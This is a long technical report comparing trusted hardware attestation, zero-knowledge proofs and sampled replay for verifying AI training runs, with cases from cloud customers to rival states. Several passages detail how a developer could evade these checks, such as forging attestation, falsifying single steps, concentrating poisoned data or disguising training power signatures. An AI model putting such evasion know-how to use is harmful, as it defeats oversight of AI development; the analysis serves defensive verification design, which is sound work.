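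Exploiting a flaw in a proof system is also easier than attacking trusted hardware, because it takes a computer and some skill but no access to a data centre. Someone who steals one attestation key can sign only as one processor, whereas an equation missing from a proof system may let anyone forge any claim. Thieves have a clear reason to look for such flaws in cryptocurrencies. Rekt's *Default Settings* describes an exploit of the project FoomCash, whose verifier had been broken from the first day because someone skipped a single command.

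Old proofs are easier to deal with than old attestation reports. zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt’s Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* describes a separate flaw that let Jolt accept 1,333,338 as the output of a program that should have returned 1,333,337. The repair added one missing comparison. After such a repair, a verifier can recheck the proofs it has kept, and forgeries that relied on the flaw will fail.

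If the repair changes the equations or the hash, old proofs from honest developers will also fail. Those developers then have to make new proofs from saved data and checkpoints, but don't have to train the model again. Once an attestation key is in doubt, there is no similar way to replace a report about a finished run.

*Formal verification*, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof about the code, can rule out many of these flaws. Succinct and its partner Nethermind announced in 2025 that they had verified 62 of SP1's instructions. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, counts 51 with complete and correct proofs. One of the other proofs assumed that the same value was both 0 and 1, so it proved nothing. The work also covered each instruction separately and assumed that the zkVM joined them correctly.

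The software that checks a proof can also have flaws. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how, in July, the proof checker Lean accepted a false disproof of a famous conjecture. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

Other flaws prevent honest developers from proving their work. Gunton describes an SP1 instruction that made the prover crash on some valid inputs, and zkSecurity found seven bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM, including some of this kind. A developer could finish a costly training run and then be unable to prove that it took place.

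### The December 2026 announcement

In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a program would not remove them.

The companies did not name any algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the *post-quantum* standards from the US standards agency NIST, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

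Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight technology companies backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

The announcement matters for both kinds of training evidence because attestation reports from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA carry elliptic-curve signatures, and many proofs use elliptic-curve commitments. Nobody outside the small group that has seen the findings can tell whether they affect either kind of evidence.

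Anyone who broke the signature scheme could calculate a manufacturer's private root key from its public key and certify any number of fake chips.

### Moving to post-quantum schemes

For proofs, the simplest change is to use commitments based on hash functions. The main disadvantage is that such a proof often takes up hundreds of kilobytes, compared with a few hundred bytes for Groth16. Many zkVMs already make a hash-based proof and then compress it with an elliptic-curve proof. A verifier who can handle the larger file could ask for the hash-based proof instead.

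Attestation would be harder to change. The manufacturer would need new root keys and certificates, and every chip would need a way to make the new signatures. Signatures would grow from 64 bytes to at least 2,420 under ML-DSA, NIST's main standard, but the larger size should not be a problem for a report about a training run.

Firmware updates could probably add the new signatures to some existing chips. But a processor also checks the signature on the first firmware it loads, using code that is often built permanently into the chip. If that check relied on a broken scheme, an attacker could load false firmware, and replacing the chip might be the only full solution.

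The new schemes could also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature. Anthropic also found a quantum attack on some problems involving *lattices*, the regular grids of points behind ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the quantum attack poses no practical threat to the current standards. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against their smallest versions.

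CIRG recommends continuing the move, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and making each one easy to replace. A chip could sign every report with two such schemes, so a forger would have to break both. A scheme is much easier to replace in a proof system than in a chip with keys burned in at the factory.

### When a sound proof misleads

A proof can be free of all these flaws and still mislead a verifier who assumes it covers more than it does.

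A proof of training might cover an integer copy of a model when the developer releases the floating-point original. The verifier should require the proof's commitment to match the released file.

A proof can also be valid whatever data the developer chose. If the training set includes the answers to a public test, the proof will correctly show that the high-scoring model was trained on that data.

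A proof of training can also miss computation used to produce the training data. Suppose a developer secretly trains a large model with 10²⁶ FLOP, uses it to generate text, and then trains a small model on that text with 10²⁴ FLOP. A proof of the second run would be sound, but it would cover only about 1% of the computation used to train the two models.

The time of a run is easier to establish. If the starting weights depend on a random number made public on 1 March, and the developer publishes a commitment to the final weights on 1 June, the training must have happened between those dates, even if the proof comes later. But this would not show where the training happened, and no proof about a declared run can rule out an undeclared one on other chips.

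## Which adversary makes hardware enough, and which calls for proofs?

Hardware evidence holds up only if nobody has tampered with the server or certified a false key. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both dangers, but nobody has produced one for the training of a large language model. The choice between them depends on who might lie and what that person could do to get away with it. Five questions settle most of it:

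- *Who physically holds the machines?* The cheapest ways to forge a report on a fully updated Intel server need a few minutes alone with it.
- *Might the chip vendor help the prover?* A vendor can certify a false key without touching the server.
- *What is a successful lie worth?* The answer determines how much effort a cheat will put in, and how much risk the cheat will accept.
- *What must stay secret, and from whom?* Some verifiers may see the data and weights, while others are the very people the prover wants to hide them from.
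- *How many years must the evidence last?* A payment takes minutes to settle, but a treaty might run for decades.

On the value of a lie, Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, borrows a rule that cryptographers use for cheats who need to stay hidden. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of discovery × cost of discovery > gain from cheating

If, for example, a lie would earn a company $100 million and discovery would cost it $2 billion, the lie loses money on average whenever the chance of discovery is above 5%. A verifier therefore doesn't always need evidence that is impossible to forge.

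Hardware is a weaker choice when the evidence must last for years, because old reports stop passing verification once the vendor revokes the platform that signed them. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes repeating the computation on a repaired machine when this happens. That is practical for the software audits Imamura had in mind, but much less practical for a 67-day training run.

### The case for trusting a machine

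People who distrust each other have long relied on a neutral third party, such as an escrow agent. In *Confidential Computing Proofs*, Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues (2024) argue that a TEE can now do that job. In their example, a boat owner wants to confirm that a customer is old enough, has a sailing licence and can pay, but the customer doesn't want to hand over the documents that prove this. Both can read a short program that checks the documents. A TEE runs the program and signs the answer without showing the documents to the owner.

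A zero-knowledge proof could establish the same thing, but producing one takes several orders of magnitude more computation than the task itself, whereas Russinovich and colleagues put the overhead of recent TEEs below 10%. Ordinary file formats are also hard to handle in proofs. For example, proving possession of a valid chain of web certificates took about three million equations, which would take a recent prover a minute or two.

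TEEs have another advantage when several parties contribute secrets. Whoever computes a zero-knowledge proof has to see all the private data behind it, but a TEE can combine a hospital's records with a developer's training code without revealing either party's secrets to the other.

Russinovich and colleagues also acknowledge that if a cosmic ray flips a bit undetected, a TEE may sign the wrong result, whereas a zero-knowledge proof would fail to verify. They concede that the hardware assumptions "may be unacceptable for some applications". All six work for Microsoft, which rents out TEEs, and they were writing a year before TEE.fail. Their argument is now strongest where the person making the claim has no physical access to the machine.

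### A customer renting a cloud

A company that rents GPUs and wants to know that nobody tampered with its training run is in the easiest position, because the cloud provider holds the machines and has no stake in the result. The company doesn't have to trust the provider's software, but it still has to trust the provider not to attack the circuits (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*).

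*Proof of Cloud* considers it reasonable to bet that a provider won't attack its own servers, since it would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. Old firmware or an unmeasured setting is likely to cause a problem sooner than such an attack. For this customer, a fresh attestation report from an up-to-date machine, with signed evidence of its location, would be enough. A zero-knowledge proof would suit the customer badly even if it added no overhead, because the provider's machines would need access to the data to compute it.

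### A researcher reporting results

A researcher who claims that a new method works has a motive to cheat and may own the computer. Imamura recommends that nobody with such a motive have physical access to the machine that issues the certificates, and suggests a neutral host such as a cloud company.

Renting a machine doesn't stop the researcher from running the experiment many times and publishing only the best result. Suppose a useless method looks good by chance in 5% of runs. The chance that it looks good at least once in 20 runs is

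1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Neither kind of evidence would expose this. The remedy is to publish a commitment to the planned runs in advance and then report all of them.

If the data can be public, the researcher can release everything and let others recompute the steps, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues did with OPEN-1B. That evidence will remain valid after the vendor stops supporting the chip. If the data is private and the network has about ten million parameters, a zero-knowledge proof is already practical.

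### A company answering to its own regulator

A large developer often controls its own data centre, so the assumption that nobody has tampered with the servers is the first to fail. Vendor collusion is a smaller worry here than it is between states.

The regulator can also send inspectors, demand records, question staff and impose fines, which a cloud customer can't. It needs only a good enough chance of exposing a lie. Attestation reports from machines that inspectors have sealed, together with saved checkpoints for recomputing randomly chosen steps, would probably be enough to check a declared run. The regulator could do the recomputation on the company's premises, so the weights would stay there.

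### Strangers pooling GPUs

Some networks pay strangers to contribute GPUs to a shared job. Each owner has physical possession of the machine, can profit by claiming work that wasn't done, and may be anonymous. A cheat who loses one account can open another, so getting caught is only a minor setback and the rule about deterrence no longer applies.

Attestation is weakest here, because any owner can attempt a forgery like TEE.fail. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one such forgery passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsense.

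Repeating the work, as blockchain nodes do, is a better check. Suppose one cheat controls 30% of the GPUs, and the network gives every task to three GPUs at random. The cheat controls all three in only

0.3³ = 2.7%

of cases. In the rest, at least one honest machine returns a different answer. This triples the computation and requires deterministic software. A network could save money by repeating only some tasks and holding a deposit that a cheat would forfeit. Every machine sees the data, so the method suits public data best. A zero-knowledge proof would work for small jobs, but the stranger computing it would see the data too.

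### Rival states

Asad and colleagues write that AMD's technology replaces trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one". A cloud customer may welcome that, but a government can't if a rival's laws bind that company. So trust in the vendor is the first assumption to fail between states.

A chip that both sides trust would be very hard to build. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon during manufacture. They added no circuitry, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. In nuclear arms control, three decades of work on electronics that both sides could trust succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya recommends that each state check the results on processors it made itself.

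Defenders of trusted hardware can reply that cheap physical attacks matter much less when inspectors control the building, because nobody can install an interposer on a machine they can't reach, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes. Cankaya also treats guarded buildings as a prerequisite. Monitors would record who enters and which devices they touch, and inspectors would examine random components. A cheating state would have to get past these checks every time.

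On-site inspection addresses interposer attacks but not a compromised vendor. A government that can order a chipmaker to certify a false key doesn't need physical access to the machines. Inspectors may also arrive too late, since someone who extracted a key before the treaty could still use it to sign reports afterwards. Replacing the machines under supervision would deal with stolen keys but not with a backdoor installed at the factory.

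The case for proofs is strongest here, because a proof doesn't depend on any vendor. Cankaya still keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second choice until they mature, and would instead recompute random samples inside the monitored building. The inspecting state would receive only hashes, while the operator would store the underlying data. Investigators could recheck old records with better software, so a cheater would have to fool tools that don't exist yet. The two states would also have to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, because a cheater could blame it on a faulty chip.

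### The missing 1%

So far, each case has concerned a run that somebody declared. Regulators and treaty parties also care about undeclared runs, and neither attestation nor proofs can rule those out alone. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, whose operator secretly diverts 1% of the computing power:

100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

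A treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya works, sets 10²⁴ FLOP as its stricter limit. If each GPU ran constantly at the 400 trillion FLOP per second that Meta sustained, the hidden run would take about 289 days to reach that limit.

The operator could run the hidden work in a second confidential virtual machine, which the declared one cannot detect, or on unlisted chips. Either way, the attestation reports and proofs that the verifier receives could all be valid.

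A verifier can require the operator to account for how the known GPUs are used. Recomputing randomly chosen jobs would show whether the operator had overstated how much computation those jobs needed. Gloria Z also suggests having a GPU run a quick calculation on the weights it is supposed to hold in memory. If its memory held something else, the result would arrive too late.

### Evidence from outside the machines

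Chip inventories are a natural starting point because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that governments could track new chips from the factory onwards, but existing chips are harder to track. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands of the others, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Knowing a chip's owner also doesn't reveal its location, and Epoch AI identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips.

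Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but developers can split a run among much smaller sites that exchange updates only occasionally. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that a site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. Such a site would stand out on its own electricity meter because it draws power steadily day and night. Of 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six used power that steadily. The electricity company in British Columbia has already tracked down cannabis farms that were stealing similar amounts of power, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

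The method is much weaker if the chips share a meter with a large factory. Inspectors would then have to visit sites that might house the chips, and Parshall estimates that many scenarios would require about as many visits as the US workplace safety agency makes each year, roughly 30,000. The analysis leaves out sites that generate their own electricity off the grid.

Inside a known data centre, total power use reveals little if the diverted GPUs are reported as busy with permitted work. The pattern of power use can reveal more, because GPUs in training alternate between calculating and exchanging data. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a facility-wide power meter and wrote software to track this rhythm as it drifts. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data.

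They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the software still detected at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

These are good results for a large hidden run, but they don't cover the missing 1%. The main run in the simulation used 90% of the peak power, and the researchers treated four smaller training runs, at 1.25% each, as innocent background. They also searched for between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, while the later steps of the Llama 3.1 run lasted about six seconds each, or about 0.17 steps per second, which is below that range.

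Network traffic offers another check. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods notes that large training runs need very fast links between chips, so limiting those links makes such runs harder. Cankaya would record hashes of all the traffic entering and leaving each group of servers and make the operator explain random samples. The links that carry gradients between GPUs are faster and harder to tap than the links into and out of each group.

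Baker and colleagues also include interviews and whistleblower programmes, which can reveal what instruments miss. These need little new technology but depend on how loyal the staff are to the operator. Uppsala University (2026) proposes that anomalies in grid or chip-export data should trigger inspections automatically, because states tend not to demand an inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally.

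| Case | Who holds the machines | Assumption that fails first | What must stay secret | How long the evidence must last | Evidence that would suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer | A provider with no stake in the claim | The software is up to date and fully measured | Data and weights, from the provider | While the customer uses the model | A fresh attestation report with proof of location |
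| Researcher | The researcher, or a cloud provider | The published run is the only run | Sometimes the data, from readers | Decades | Runs registered in advance, with public recomputation, a neutral host or a proof for a small model |
| Company and domestic regulator | The company | Nobody has tampered with the servers | Weights and methods, from competitors | While the model is in use | Attestation from inspected machines, recomputed samples, and power and chip records |
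| Strangers pooling GPUs | Each stranger | The owner has not forged the report | Little, if the data is public | Until payment, or until the job ends | Repeated work with deposits, or proofs for small jobs |
| Rival states | The state under inspection | The chip vendor is independent | Weights, data and code, from the other state | The life of the treaty | Guarded buildings, recomputation on each side's own processors, proofs where affordable, and outside evidence of hidden chips |

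## Can a small trusted processor check training done on ordinary GPUs?

Running a whole job on confidential GPUs protects every step, but the verifier has to trust every server in the cluster. *Replay* needs much less trusted hardware. The developer trains on ordinary GPUs and commits to the intermediate states. Later, a trusted party or an enclave in a CPU's TEE recomputes a random sample of the steps. This is likely to catch a developer who cheats throughout a run, but it is likely to miss one who needs to falsify only a single step.

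### Commitment before challenge

A replay check has four stages:

1. *Commitment.* At each step, the prover hashes the weights, the optimizer state and the batch. It sends the hashes to the verifier and stores the data behind them.
2. *Challenge.* The verifier picks some steps at random.
3. *Recomputation.* For each chosen step t, the prover gives the checker wₜ, sₜ and Bₜ. The checker confirms that they match the hashes and runs the step.
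4. *Verdict.* The step passes if the result agrees with the committed wₜ₊₁ and sₜ₊₁. Otherwise the verifier rejects the run.

The order matters because a prover who knew in advance which steps would be checked could carry out those steps honestly and falsify the others. Even a hint could help, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends finishing the whole job before checking any of it. A cloud provider that sees the enclave working during training could learn how often the customer checks and which parts of the run the customer tends to choose.

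The challenge can also come from a hash of the commitments, as in the Fiat–Shamir transform. But a trainer who could calculate that hash might change harmless details until the hash selected only honest steps. In Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma mix a secret into the hash and change the secret after every use. They also treat an abandoned run as a failure, so a trainer can't keep restarting until the sample misses the false steps. That rule would need an exception for crashes, which are frequent in large runs.

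### What a sample can catch

Suppose the prover falsifies a share f of the steps, and the verifier samples m steps independently. Each sampled step is honest with probability 1 − f, so all of them are honest with probability (1 − f)ᵐ. The chance of catching the prover is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If a company skips 10% of the steps to save money, checking 44 steps gives a 1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 99% chance of catching it, however long the run is.

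If the company falsifies only one of the 1.15 million steps in the Llama 3.1 run, the verifier has about a 0.004% chance of finding it with the same 44 checks. Checking 1% of the steps raises the chance to about 1%. To have a 50% chance, the verifier would have to check half the steps, even if it never picked the same step twice.

One false step can be enough to change the whole model. For example, the prover could secretly train a different model and swap in its weights at step 600,000. Only that step would fail a check. A verifier who could see how far the weights moved at each step might notice the jump, but a few poisoned documents in one batch would be harder to spot.

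Jin and colleagues cite a backdoor experiment that used 1,401 poisoned examples. In their batches of 16, these would span at least 88 steps. They check training in blocks of four steps, so checking 10% of the blocks that read in data would catch the poisoning about 90% of the time. But if each example were 1,000 tokens long, all 1,401 would fit into less than a tenth of one 16-million-token batch in the Llama run. Larger batches therefore make poisoned data easier to hide when only some blocks are checked, although a backdoor planted in a single step might fade during the rest of training.

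Repeating the whole run would catch even one false step. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes how an auditor can do this and then prove where the trainer cheated. The trainer and the auditor each build a Merkle tree of their checkpoints. If the roots differ, they compare hashes level by level, following the earliest branch that differs. With a checkpoint for each of 1.15 million steps, 21 such comparisons would find the first disagreement, and a judge would have to rerun only that step. One honest auditor is enough, but the auditor needs about as much computing power as the trainer and has to see the data and weights.

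### Getting two machines to agree

Different chips round differently, so an honest recomputation may not match the recorded hash. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues addressed this by having the trainer calculate at higher precision than the model needs and then round each layer's results. This usually removes the small differences between chips, but it can fail when a value is close to a rounding boundary. If the machines were rounding to whole numbers, for example, one might get 2.4999 and round down while the other got 2.5001 and rounded up. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice when its own result is close to the boundary.

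Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical weights on three types of GPU. They trained a 23-million-parameter image classifier and fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. The GPT-2 logs took up about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the logged choices in a typical step.

OPEN-1B needs no rounding logs, because its training is bitwise reproducible. The model has about 14 times as many parameters as that GPT-2, and its developers trained it from scratch. An auditor can use an ordinary CPU, an Apple chip or an NVIDIA GPU. The main disadvantage is slower training. Donaghy and colleagues found that standard optimized software processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second on the same 48 GPUs. Their run also hashed the model's state at every step, which added about six seconds per step and widened the gap to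 6.7 times. They expect hashing on the GPUs to remove most of that added time.

*Hawkeye* (2026) imitates the rounding of NVIDIA's matrix units on a CPU, which avoids slowing down the GPUs. In tests on several GPU types, it reproduced every bit of the products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The verifier needs to know only which GPU did the original work. The method covers only matrix multiplication, so a full replay would still have to match the other operations, including the sums across GPUs.

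Some developers already make their training repeatable. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. It also reports that rewriting GPU routines to fix the order of operations reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%. If the system is deterministic, a verifier with the same hardware and software could compare hashes directly. An enclave on a CPU would still need a tool like Hawkeye, or would have to accept approximate matches.

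### Three systems from 2026

AF-Tune, by Jin and colleagues, uses an enclave to check fine-tuning. *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, by Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), uses an enclave to certify private training on GPUs that may have no confidential mode. Training Witnesses has the trainer replay sampled steps.

| System | What recomputes the sample | Largest language model tested | Added training time | What the verifier still has to trust |
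|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF-Tune | An Intel CPU enclave at the cloud provider | 14 billion parameters, fully fine-tuned on 2,048 examples | 11–36% on models of 8 and 14 billion parameters | The enclave, and that unchecked blocks are honest |
| TEE-certified private training | An AMD confidential virtual machine beside the GPU | About 350 million parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA | 4.4–14.9% when checking 10% of steps | The virtual machine, and that a few false steps do little harm |
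| Training Witnesses | The trainer's own GPUs | 2.02 billion parameters, trained on 100 million tokens | At most 19%, with at most 11% more memory | An obfuscated program on the trainer's machine, in the version tested |

### AF-Tune

AF-Tune is for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they are not allowed to see. The enclave in the tests had 16 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold a large model and its training state. Jin and colleagues therefore divide the job into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps. The provider hashes the numbers that pass between blocks, including the weights and gradients, and the enclave can recompute any block from its stored inputs.

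Each block's output is the next block's input. The chain starts from the customer's own hash of the training data and the hash of the original model. The provider must publish the model's hash before the customer signs a contract. The weights never leave the provider's machines, and the customer receives only the result of the enclave's check.

For 2,048 examples, the provider had to store between 131 and 304 gigabytes of intermediate data. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the enclave took 48 seconds to check a block of four layers and eight steps. Checking every block on one enclave would take more than an hour and a half, while the job took 76 seconds. Several enclaves can share the work, and they don't need GPUs.

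The overheads in the table are for SGD, a simpler optimizer than Adam. With AdamW, a common version of Adam, the overhead on the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 21% to 33%. The 14-billion-parameter model did not fit in the GPU's memory with AdamW.

An enclave that checked 5% of the blocks would have an 87% chance of catching a provider who skipped a quarter of the steps. But a provider who altered a tenth of the parameters at a single step would have a 50% chance of escaping detection even if the enclave checked half the blocks.

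The enclave accepts a result if it is within a set distance of the recorded one. Jin and colleagues tried to plant backdoors by altering the weights and found that this took changes far larger than the rounding errors. However, they tested only a single change. Each block starts from the recorded weights, so a provider might be able to make much smaller changes in successive blocks.

### Private training on older GPUs

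Ge and colleagues deal with such accumulated changes by keeping a running total. Their system certifies differentially private training, which adds noise that usually makes the model less accurate. A company therefore has a reason to claim that it added noise when it didn't.

The enclave keeps the weights and optimizer state and generates the noise, while an ordinary GPU calculates the gradients. After the GPU commits to a gradient, the enclave secretly selects it for checking with a probability of 10%. The GPU receives the noise for that step only after making its commitment. Checks run while training continues, and the enclave certifies the model only if all of them pass. For the language models, training entirely inside the enclave would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as training on the GPU.

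When a check finds a small difference, the enclave adds it to a running total and stops the run if the total exceeds a limit. When it finds a larger difference, it repeats the calculation at higher precision and accepts only a limited number of such cases. In the GPT-2 tests, a dishonest trainer had at most a 5% chance of getting past these limits with small errors whose combined effect was more than that of about 9.5 fully forged steps. The limits depend on the hardware and software, so each combination needs its own.

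This design also limits how much one false step can change the model. The enclave updates the weights itself and rejects any gradient above a fixed size, even on steps it doesn't check, so the GPU can't swap in a different model.

A trainer who forges 50 gradients has a 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5% chance of being caught. Ge and colleagues tolerate smaller numbers of forgeries because forging seemed to bring little benefit. In their tests, 50 forged steps improved the model's score by less than one point on every task except one, where the gain was 2.3 points.

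Those attacks were meant to make the model more accurate. A trainer who wanted to expose one person's data could do much more harm. With 50,000 records and 50 false steps out of 5,000, the researchers' worst-case formula implies that the formal privacy guarantee could become about 10,000 times weaker.

### Training Witnesses

Training Witnesses needs no enclave, because the trainer's own GPUs replay about 1% of the updates. The verifier reads the resulting certificate without repeating any training, so it needs some assurance that the trainer's software recorded the run and chose the sample honestly. Liu and Sharma describe two ways to provide this.

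The formal protocol uses a zkVM to prove that a small program did the recording and sampling correctly. The practical version replaces the zkVM with an obfuscated program that runs on a machine the trainer fully controls. Its scrambled code is meant to stop the trainer from copying its secrets or changing what it does. The overheads in the table are for the practical version, so they don't show how much time the zkVM would add.

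Liu and Sharma asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to forge a certificate, and it failed after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit and do not claim that the obfuscation is completely secure. One failed attack is weak evidence of security. Researchers obtained PowerDVD's disc keys even though the software protected them with hardware isolation.

Even if the program is secure, checking 1% of the updates has a 37% chance of missing all of the false ones if there are 100, and a 0.7% chance if there are 500. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of harmful amounts of poisoned data, but they spread the poison evenly over the run in their tests. An attacker who put it all into a few updates would be much harder to catch.

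Some changes to the weights could go undetected even when the system checks the step where they occur. The replay compares the whole optimizer state, but for the weights it compares only a compact fingerprint and one randomly chosen value. In tests on a 100-million-parameter model, Liu and Sharma could not find a harmful change that left the fingerprint the same.

### Compared with running the whole job on confidential GPUs

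Confidential GPUs cover every step, so if the hardware is sound and the measured program checks its data, nobody can insert a poisoned batch. Replay leaves most steps unchecked, but the training GPUs need no security features and the verifier doesn't have to trust NVIDIA's attestation. If a tampered GPU returns false results, they can still fail a check. Srivastava and colleagues point out that when the whole job runs in TEEs, by contrast, one stolen GPU key can remove every guarantee.

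Replay with an enclave still depends on the enclave's attestation report. In AF-Tune and the system for private training, the enclave runs on a server controlled by the party under suspicion, and both systems exclude attacks on the TEE from their threat models. Researchers have produced false reports signed by the same kinds of Intel and AMD processors that these systems use. Anyone able to do this could forge a favourable verdict without replaying any of the training.

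A few checking servers would be easier to guard than the 2,048 servers in the Llama 3.1 run. With AF-Tune, the checking servers could be in a building that the verifier controls, if the developer agreed to send encrypted weights there. The enclave for private training, by contrast, has to stay close to the GPU because it takes part in every step.

Checking a very large model on CPUs would be slow but might be feasible. A late step of the Llama 3.1 run took 16,384 GPUs about six seconds, or 27 GPU-hours. If an enclave were eight to nine times slower than one GPU, as in the tests by Ge and colleagues, it would need nine or ten days to recompute that step. With one enclave server per check, the 44 checks that would expose a company skipping 10% of its steps would also take about ten days. This estimate is rough because the tests used much smaller models and a different GPU, and the enclaves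 would have to divide each step into blocks to fit it in memory.

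## Does adding proofs to hardware evidence reduce what must be trusted?

A verifier who doubts an attestation report could also ask for a zero-knowledge proof. If both support the same claim and the verifier requires both, a cheat has to forge the report and break the proof system. Many real combinations do not meet both conditions, and some give a cheat more ways to succeed than hardware evidence alone would.

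### Both, either, or a part each

The risk of cheating when proofs are combined with hardware evidence is calculated in the same way as for chips from two vendors. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of being able to forge an attestation report and, independently, a 2% chance of knowing a flaw in the proof system. If the verifier demands both kinds of evidence for the same claim, the chance that the developer can cheat is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2%. If the verifier accepts either kind, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 11.8%. It is also 11.8% if each kind covers a different part of the claim, such as a report about the data and a proof about the arithmetic.

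| Arrangement | If someone forges the attestation report | If the proof system has a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Both required for the same claim | The proof still blocks a false claim | The report still blocks a false claim |
| Either accepted | A false claim passes | A false claim passes |
| Each covers a different part | The hardware's part can be false | The proof's part can be false |
| Report accepted unless a proof contradicts it | A false claim passes unless somebody disputes it in time | A false proof can overturn a true report |

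The 0.2% figure holds only if the two failures are independent. If the TEE and the zkVM run the same training program, and that program miscounts the computation, both will confirm the wrong number. Requiring both also burdens honest developers, because a revoked chip or a crash in the proving software is enough to spoil their evidence.

Adding a proof doesn't reduce how much the hardware must be trusted to keep data secret. Suppose a hospital sends patient records to a TEE, which trains a model on them and computes a proof. Someone who breaks into the TEE still can't prove a false result, but they can read the records.

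### Proofs with an outside witness

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the most detailed plan for combining proofs with hardware evidence. In their plan, the developer trains on ordinary GPUs without a TEE. At every step, the GPUs hash six arrays of numbers in each layer, including its input and output, and the developer adds the hashes to a public chain. A separate device, the witness, hashes the data passing between servers.

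The developer uses the hash function Poseidon, which suits proofs because checking that one value belongs to a hashed array takes about 1,500 equations, compared with about 150,000 for SHA-256. The witness uses SHA-256 because network hardware can calculate it much faster than Poseidon.

The auditor commits to a secret random seed before training and reveals it only after signing the last link of the chain. The seed determines which numbers to check.

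The paper works through an example with a two-layer network split across two servers. The first server multiplies its inputs by its weights, replaces negative results with zero, and sends the results to the second. To check one of these results, the zkVM confirms that:

- the inputs and weights match the developer's hashes
- multiplying and adding them, with the GPU's rounding, gives the recorded result
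- the same number appears in the right place in the message that the witness hashed

The last check requires two kinds of evidence for the same number. The developer has the only record of numbers that never leave a server.

The developer produces three types of proof, starting with the *genesis proof* at the start. The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset, and the developer runs one full training step on them from the committed starting weights. The developer then proves that the items came from the dataset and that the step followed the committed recipe. It can't prepare the step in advance because it doesn't know which items the auditor will pick. A developer could still pass off trained weights as a random start, a problem the paper leaves to a later version.

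*Step proofs* cover samples from the rest of the run. The researchers estimate that 1,024 GPUs would take 20 seconds to prove a single operation, just under two minutes for one layer's forward pass, and seven hours for a complete step. Their example for a run of 100,000 steps therefore includes 10,000 checks of single operations but only ten complete steps.

*Running limits* let a developer promise in advance to stay below a threshold. Each step proof adds the step's computation to a running total and shows that the total is within the limit:

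F(t) = F(t − 1) + computation in step t, with F(t) ≤ limit

The Llama 3.1 run averaged about 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per step. With a limit of 10²⁵ total FLOP, its developer could not have produced a valid proof for any step after about the 300,000th. A similar rule could limit the share of training data that a public classifier flags as hazardous.

The running total is fully secure only if every step has a proof, and the basic design proves only a sample. This matters less for computation than for other limits, because the recipe fixes the amount per step and the witness can count the steps from the network traffic. Other ways of understating computation are also easy to catch. If a developer trained on twice the declared amount of data, half the steps would use data outside the commitment, and seven random checks of the inputs would expose this with probability

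1 − (1/2)⁷ ≈ 99%

### A network tap or an attested card

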